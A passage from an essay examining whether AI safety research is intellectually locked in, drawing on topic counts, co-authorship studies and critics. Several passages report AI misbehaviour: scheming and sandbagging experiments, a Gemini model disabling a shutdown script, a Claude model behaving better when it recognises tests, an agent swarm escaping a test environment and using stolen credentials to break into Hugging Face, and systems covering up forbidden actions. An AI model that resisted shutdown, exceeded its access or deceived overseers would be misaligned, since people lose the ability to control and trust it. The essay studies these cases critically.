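where sᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the papers. If four topics each had a quarter of the papers, the sum would be 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number would be 4. If one of the four had 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the effective number would be only 1.06, because the three small topics would hardly matter. The sum of squares is the one Uzzi used for New York's dress contractors.

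| Topic | Papers | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 0.080 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 0.039 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 0.016 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 0.015 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 0.007 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 0.005 |
| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11.5% | 0.002 in total |
| All | 2,328 | 100% | 0.164 |

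The effective number of topics is 1/0.164, or about 6, which means the papers are as concentrated as they would be if they were split evenly among six topics. The same calculation for the technical staff on McAleese's list gives about 31 organisations, so the field is less concentrated by employer than by topic.

The result depends on how topics are divided. Adversarial robustness research tries to make models withstand inputs designed to mislead them, and red-teaming searches for inputs that make them misbehave. Treating these as one topic would be reasonable and would lower the effective number of topics to about 5. Splitting interpretability into several methods would raise it. Frenken and colleagues' measures of variety have the same weakness.

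Six by itself is therefore neither alarming nor reassuring. Changes in the mix of topics are more informative. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on deception and on monitoring models has since grown from almost nothing. This suggests that researchers have not all stayed with the topic that was largest when they arrived. But researchers on different topics may still share assumptions about which dangers matter, and counting topics would not reveal this.

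Conference papers also give a distorted view of what the specialised organisations do. The three conferences accepted only 9 papers on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. They accepted 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it. Much of this work appears in preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, which the classification did not cover.

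McAleese's list shows how large the distortion could be. Three organisations that he classes under evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, have 17 percent of the technical staff. Only 2.4 percent of the conference papers are about testing for dangerous capabilities, which is a large part of what such organisations do. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because McAleese puts each organisation in a single category and so counts all of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability. But a newcomer who judged the field by its conferences would badly underestimate how much of this work is done.

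Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for work on high-stakes uses and problems of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found it in only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' papers. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to the companies' control of data about how people use their products, and neither cause depends on where the researchers live.

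### Who writes with whom

Research on harm from AI has long had two camps. AI safety researchers have tended to emphasise loss of control and catastrophe, while AI ethics researchers have emphasised fairness, accountability and existing harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two camps work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

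They labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. They then labelled each author based on the labels of his or her papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties were within safety or within ethics. Since the two groups had similar numbers of ties, one would expect this share to be about half if people chose co-authors without regard to subject.

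Part of this gap follows from how authors are labeled. When two people write a paper that contains only safety keywords, it counts toward a safety label for both, so coauthors are likely to end up with the same label. A pure safety author can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because that paper would have to be purely safety and purely ethics at once. Every tie between the two groups must therefore involve someone with a mixed record, whom the calculation appears to have assigned to one side.

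Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both safety and ethics, while 27 percent were purely safety and 22 percent purely ethics. This overlap makes it hard to call the two communities isolated. However, keywords can exaggerate it, because a safety paper that mentions fairness once may count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the camps. The underlying table is about authors rather than papers. In it, the best-connected 5 percent of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety author to an ethics author. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. In most co-authorship networks, a few people with many co-authors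 lie on most of the short chains. The result is therefore little evidence that the links between safety and ethics in particular are fragile.

Their better evidence for a gap is how often a safety author and an ethics author are linked through a chain of co-authors. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of these pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. The gap seems real but moderate, closer to a sparse connection between the two fields than to one of Burt's structural holes.

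Other comparisons define the safety camp by employer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) builds its collection of safety papers partly from a list of individual authors and 35 laboratories, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This method includes work not presented at conferences, but it makes the listed organisations look more central than they would in a collection chosen by subject.

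Roytburg and Miller's study measures separation by subject, not by place. A safety researcher in Berkeley who co-authors papers only with safety researchers in Beijing would count as insular, but one who works with an ethics researcher across the corridor would count as a bridge. Testing whether the Bay Area is closed to outside ideas would require adding each author's city to the data and comparing local co-authorships with distant ones.

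## Whether AI safety resembles a locked-in cluster

Until someone collects those data, the claim that AI safety researchers think too much alike rests on interviews, personal impressions and a comparison with an older science. Critics also mean different things by it. Some think researchers study too few topics, others think they share doubtful premises, and others object that they have the same friends and politics.

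### What the critics say

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes the fullest case that AI safety resembles a locked-in cluster. Until recently, most academics considered worries about catastrophic AI "very fringe", so people who had them built their own institutions. A newcomer can now train, find a grant and publish without leaving those institutions. The best-known funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI.

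Professional and personal ties overlap. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. It began as a project of another research centre, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. According to Transformer, nearly all safety researchers in the Bay Area have close friends or partners in their own office or at an AI company.

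Outsiders review little AI safety research. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

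This is good evidence of who knows whom, but weaker evidence that these ties have changed anyone's conclusions, because Transformer doesn't systematically compare the field with others. As it points out, academics often marry each other too, and machine learning researchers in general now read papers long before they pass peer review. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so it helps fund criticism of its own circle.

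In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often an apt pair of signs would turn up by chance. Herbert Terrace had hoped to succeed with a chimpanzee of his own, but he found from recordings of its sessions that the trainers were unknowingly prompting its signs. Funders withdrew after he published this finding.

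Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. They took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but the result fits equally well with the explanation that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, though the model may have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model the same kind of conflicting instructions in a harmless setting, such as recommending desserts, to see whether it wavers just as much.

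Summerfield and colleagues warn of "groupthink" because a small set of overlapping authors, who expect human-level AI soon, wrote most of the papers on AI scheming. But they don't count the authors or test whether outsiders' papers were any better. Location also seems a poor explanation for the flaws in this research, since ape-language researchers made similar mistakes in Nevada, California and New York, and the scheming papers came from London as well as California. Summerfield and colleagues also say that scheming may be a real danger and that some of the research already uses good methods.

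On the field's own forums, some people argue that researchers who live in Berkeley seldom meet conservatives, judges, officials or financiers, whose support any law on AI would need. As a result, they say, these researchers explain the danger in terms that appeal mainly to people like themselves. This argument rests largely on personal experience. Those who make it may also accept the technical case about AI, in which case they are complaining about lost allies rather than mistaken research.

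### Narrow topics, shared premises and similar people

A hypothetical institute in Berkeley could have 20 researchers who share houses, friends and politics but work on ten unrelated methods, while 20 strangers in 20 countries could all work on the same one. Scattering the Berkeley researchers or introducing the strangers to each other would not change how varied either group's methods are.

The complaint about narrow topics is the easiest to check, and it centres on interpretability, the largest topic at the main conferences. Mechanistic interpretability tries to establish how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on it "misguided" and attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant makers associated with them. Other researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering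 existing methods. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more benign reasons for the field's popularity: students need advisers, there is free pizza, and funders need people to fund.

The complaint about premises concerns beliefs such as the idea that AI will soon match human abilities, or that a capable system will tend to seek power. Many early researchers took these ideas from the same few writers, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some researchers reply that they came to the field by other routes. One began working on AI safety before reading Bostrom's book on the subject, disliked MIRI's approach, and brought different intuitions from numerical computing. But this researcher still reached fairly similar conclusions, thinks most of the classic arguments need only modest repairs, and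 began working with others in the field almost as soon as they started thinking about it in detail.

New recruits might bring other views, but in March's simulation newcomers kept an organisation adaptable only because they did not already agree with it. Applications to MATS, the fellowship programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is close to Harvard's. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants doubt the field's main premises, and mentors admit 1 percent of the doubters but 5 percent of everyone else. They would admit 2 doubters and 40 others, so the doubters' share would fall from a fifth of applicants to about a twentieth of fellows. There is no evidence that MATS selects like this, and a mentor might prefer a sharp sceptic. Still, when there are more applicants for each place, the variety of recruits depends more on the mentors' preferences.

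People in the field also resemble each other in more ordinary ways. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* says that many jobs require or favour a move to one of a few cities, which is much harder in mid-career than just after graduating. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that few women have technical jobs in the field, although a 2025 survey found women much more worried about AI than men. When another survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, a main complaint was "being too insular". People in the field evidently see the problem, but they may not have solved it.

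Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects a broad popular movement. He argues that the field's influence depends on its expertise, and that a movement built around objections to data centres might lose sight of the risk of extinction. His argument is a reasonable reply to people who want larger protests, but it doesn't address the complaint about premises. More varied supporters wouldn't necessarily find a mistake in an experiment either, because the field needs critics who can read the code for that.

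### Funders and AI companies as large customers

Independent safety organisations depend on Coefficient Giving and a few other donors, much as the Ruhr's suppliers depended on the coal and steel companies. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so an organisation that loses its main grant may have nowhere else to apply. Directors may therefore avoid proposals that their main donor might dislike, even if the donor has never asked for anything.

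AI safety researchers are much freer than the Ruhr's suppliers were, because someone who can train and test language models can work for a university, a government institute or a company. Higher pay draws them mostly towards companies, since the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

AI companies resemble the Ruhr's large customers more than the donors do, because researchers can't get full access to the most capable models anywhere else. Many researchers think they must join a company to do relevant work, though some who did so told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Outsiders can study models that anyone can download, but a safety method that works on those may fail on more capable ones.

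Companies also decide what their employees may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A researcher who expects to publish 90 percent of papers on a harmless subject but only 50 percent on an awkward one will choose the awkward subject only if a paper on it seems at least 1.8 times as valuable. This kind of review can narrow a company's research without changing anyone's opinion. It would affect an OpenAI employee in London as much as one in San Francisco, so this kind of functional lock-in does not depend on researchers working near each other.

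### What would count as a fall in orders

A coal manager in 1960 could see how much less coal households were buying. AI safety researchers have no comparable figure for the disaster that concerns them most. Suppose one group thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 10 percent a year and another thinks it is 1 percent. Five years without a disaster have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, on the gloomier view and 0.99⁵, or 95 percent, on the other. Somebody who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now believe the more hopeful one with probability

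0.95 / (0.95 + 0.59) = 0.62

Five quiet years would therefore settle very little.

Tests can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's existing tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. When researchers suppressed part of the internal activity the model used to recognise tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Coal sales were a more reliable measure in this respect, because households did not buy more coal when sales were being counted.

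Smaller claims can fail more clearly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. At first the team judged these tools mainly by how accurately they reproduced the original activity. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure, since nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. The team learned more when it tested the tools on specific tasks, and several of the results were disappointing. Researchers can keep improving a method by its own standard without getting closer to their goal, but this team noticed the problem within about two years.

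The same team also ran the kind of check that Summerfield and colleagues recommend. In an experiment, Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. When the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Conflicting instructions explain these results better than a drive for self-preservation.

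Evidence has also begun to come from outside the laboratory. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. The incident partly answers the complaint about contrived experiments. It shows that capable agents may break into real systems to finish their work, but not that they hide long-term aims of their own.

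Belief in rapid progress makes errors harder to find. A researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has good reason to skip slow outside review, but such review is one of the few ways to discover that a shared premise is wrong. So far, AI has advanced quickly, and the academics who dismissed the subject look more mistaken than the small community they ignored. In terms of Zollman's model, isolation helped that community keep testing an idea that most of the wider network had dropped. Now that the community's ideas are widespread, isolation would be useful for people still testing the ideas it has dropped.

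### Who gains from the present agendas

AI companies gain most from the present agendas. Research on how to make powerful models behave supports their claim that they can build such models safely, while a finding that nobody should build such models would be very expensive for them. Transformer describes this as "safety-washing", in which a company warns of catastrophe and then presents itself as the responsible builder. In the survey of 17 experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

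Other people have smaller interests in continuity, as they do in every science. Grant makers want their earlier choices to look sensible, training programmes prefer subjects their mentors know, and researchers who have spent years on a method do not want to find that it is useless.

AI safety researchers disagree openly about what to demand, unlike the Ruhr's coalition for coal and steel. MIRI long treated persuading the public as a distraction but now campaigns against building superintelligence. In March 2026 its president, Nate Soares, spoke at a protest that included a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer. People who want AI companies to stop have no reason to defend research agendas that help those companies continue.

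Political lock-in also requires a way to block alternatives, such as the Ruhr companies' refusal to sell land. An AI company can deny outsiders access to its best models. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum requires the trust of its established researchers, who can turn away even people who work on alignment professionally. But anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and most recent safety papers there have no known connection to the field's established organisations. Newcomers are therefore largely shut out of work on the most advanced models, but they can enter the field in many other ways.

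### Two interpretability teams change their aims

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

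Lindsey gives two practical reasons. AI systems, including Anthropic's own, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning might soon catch less.

This is fairly strong evidence against lock-in, because two leading teams working on the field's largest topic publicly changed their aims after disappointing results or new dangers. General Motors took more than twenty years to consistently adopt methods it could see at NUMMI. But the change was much easier for the interpretability teams, because they could keep their computers and most of their skills, and no town depended on the old approach for work.

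The change also suited Anthropic, which has to explain its models' misbehaviour to customers and governments, so the episode can't show whether a team could take up an aim its employer disliked.

The two teams did not reach their conclusions independently. Google DeepMind's team used work by Lindsey's group as its leading example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of its announcement. Ties between companies probably helped the new approach spread, as they may have helped the old one. But at least one OpenAI researcher kept arguing for the more ambitious aim, so the companies have not all moved in the same direction.

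Some researchers worry that the new approach is itself too narrow. They argue that demanding a clear practical benefit within a few years steers people away from fundamental science, whose uses are hard to predict. Google DeepMind's team agrees that part of the field should continue doing fundamental science but thinks too many people already prefer it. In Grabher's terms, the two teams have improved their adaptation to the models of 2026, but their adaptability will depend on whether anyone still understands enough of the basic science when a different kind of model appears.

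### Public disputes and dismissals

People in the safety community often criticise Anthropic in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but considers that culture inadequate. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself says could escape human control. It also accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges.

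Soares and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the signatories also included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement for faster AI development.

This statement shows that the field does not simply defer to its best-known company. But the dispute is mainly about how Anthropic behaves. The statement adopts the company's own warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, so people on opposite sides can share that premise. Public disputes are therefore better evidence against political lock-in than against cognitive lock-in. The prominent signatories also work outside Anthropic, which makes it easier for them to speak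 out.

Disagreement can be riskier for employees. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

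The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

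It's unclear from the published accounts who is right, and a company needs to protect confidential information. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals may discourage others. The three researchers feared that the company's communications about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Employees who can't tell which conversation with an outside evaluator could get them fired will probably talk to evaluators less. As with Burt's supply-chain managers, a company can lose many links to the outside when only a few people leave or stop talking to outsiders.

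OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Fortune (2024) reported that former employee Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The change might weaken the work or involve more people in it.

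In these cases the pressure comes from an employer. It may stop researchers from publishing what they think, but it isn't evidence that they all think the same. Critics who attribute every failure to groupthink could miss this problem, which more varied hiring would not solve.

### Where the comparison misleads

| | Old industrial region | AI safety research | Effect on the risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
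| Stage | Old, with shrinking industries | Young and growing | Lower for now |
| Equipment | Mines, furnaces and factories | Mostly computers and software with other uses | Lower |
| Source of new work | Mainly established firms | Mostly people outside the established organisations | Lower |
| Location | One district | Bay Area, London and online | Lower if the groups really differ |
| Sign of error | Falling sales | Tests and incidents, but no overall measure | Higher |

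The comparison overstates the risk most clearly by exaggerating how hard it is to leave a line of work. Unlike a steelworker, a safety researcher who loses faith in a method can often start on another the following month with the same computer.

Growth is less reassuring, because the Ruhr was also young and growing once, and its ties and beliefs became a problem only after customers had turned away from coal. AI safety research has not yet had to shrink or abandon most of what it does, so its present openness doesn't show how it would respond if it had to. Rapid growth can also hide mistakes. If funding doubles, a poor research programme can expand even while its share of the field falls by a third, and nobody has to decide whether to close it.

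Online debate has mixed effects too. A student far from any hub can criticise a paper on the day it appears, whereas a supplier in Essen could never criticise a steel company that way. But people in London and Berkeley also read the same arguments at the same time, which can make their views more alike. London is most useful as a second hub when its researchers reach their own conclusions, as Summerfield and colleagues did about scheming.

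The comparison also understates the risk because old industrial regions had decades to recover from their mistakes. If safety researchers share a mistaken belief about how to control a very capable AI system, the first clear sign of the error might be an irreversible disaster.

The harm would also spread further. When General Motors misjudged its customers, American drivers could buy a Toyota, because Toyota had spent decades developing a different way to build cars. If the leading safety methods fail, people will need a better one that somebody has already developed, perhaps while most of the field thought it was a waste of time.
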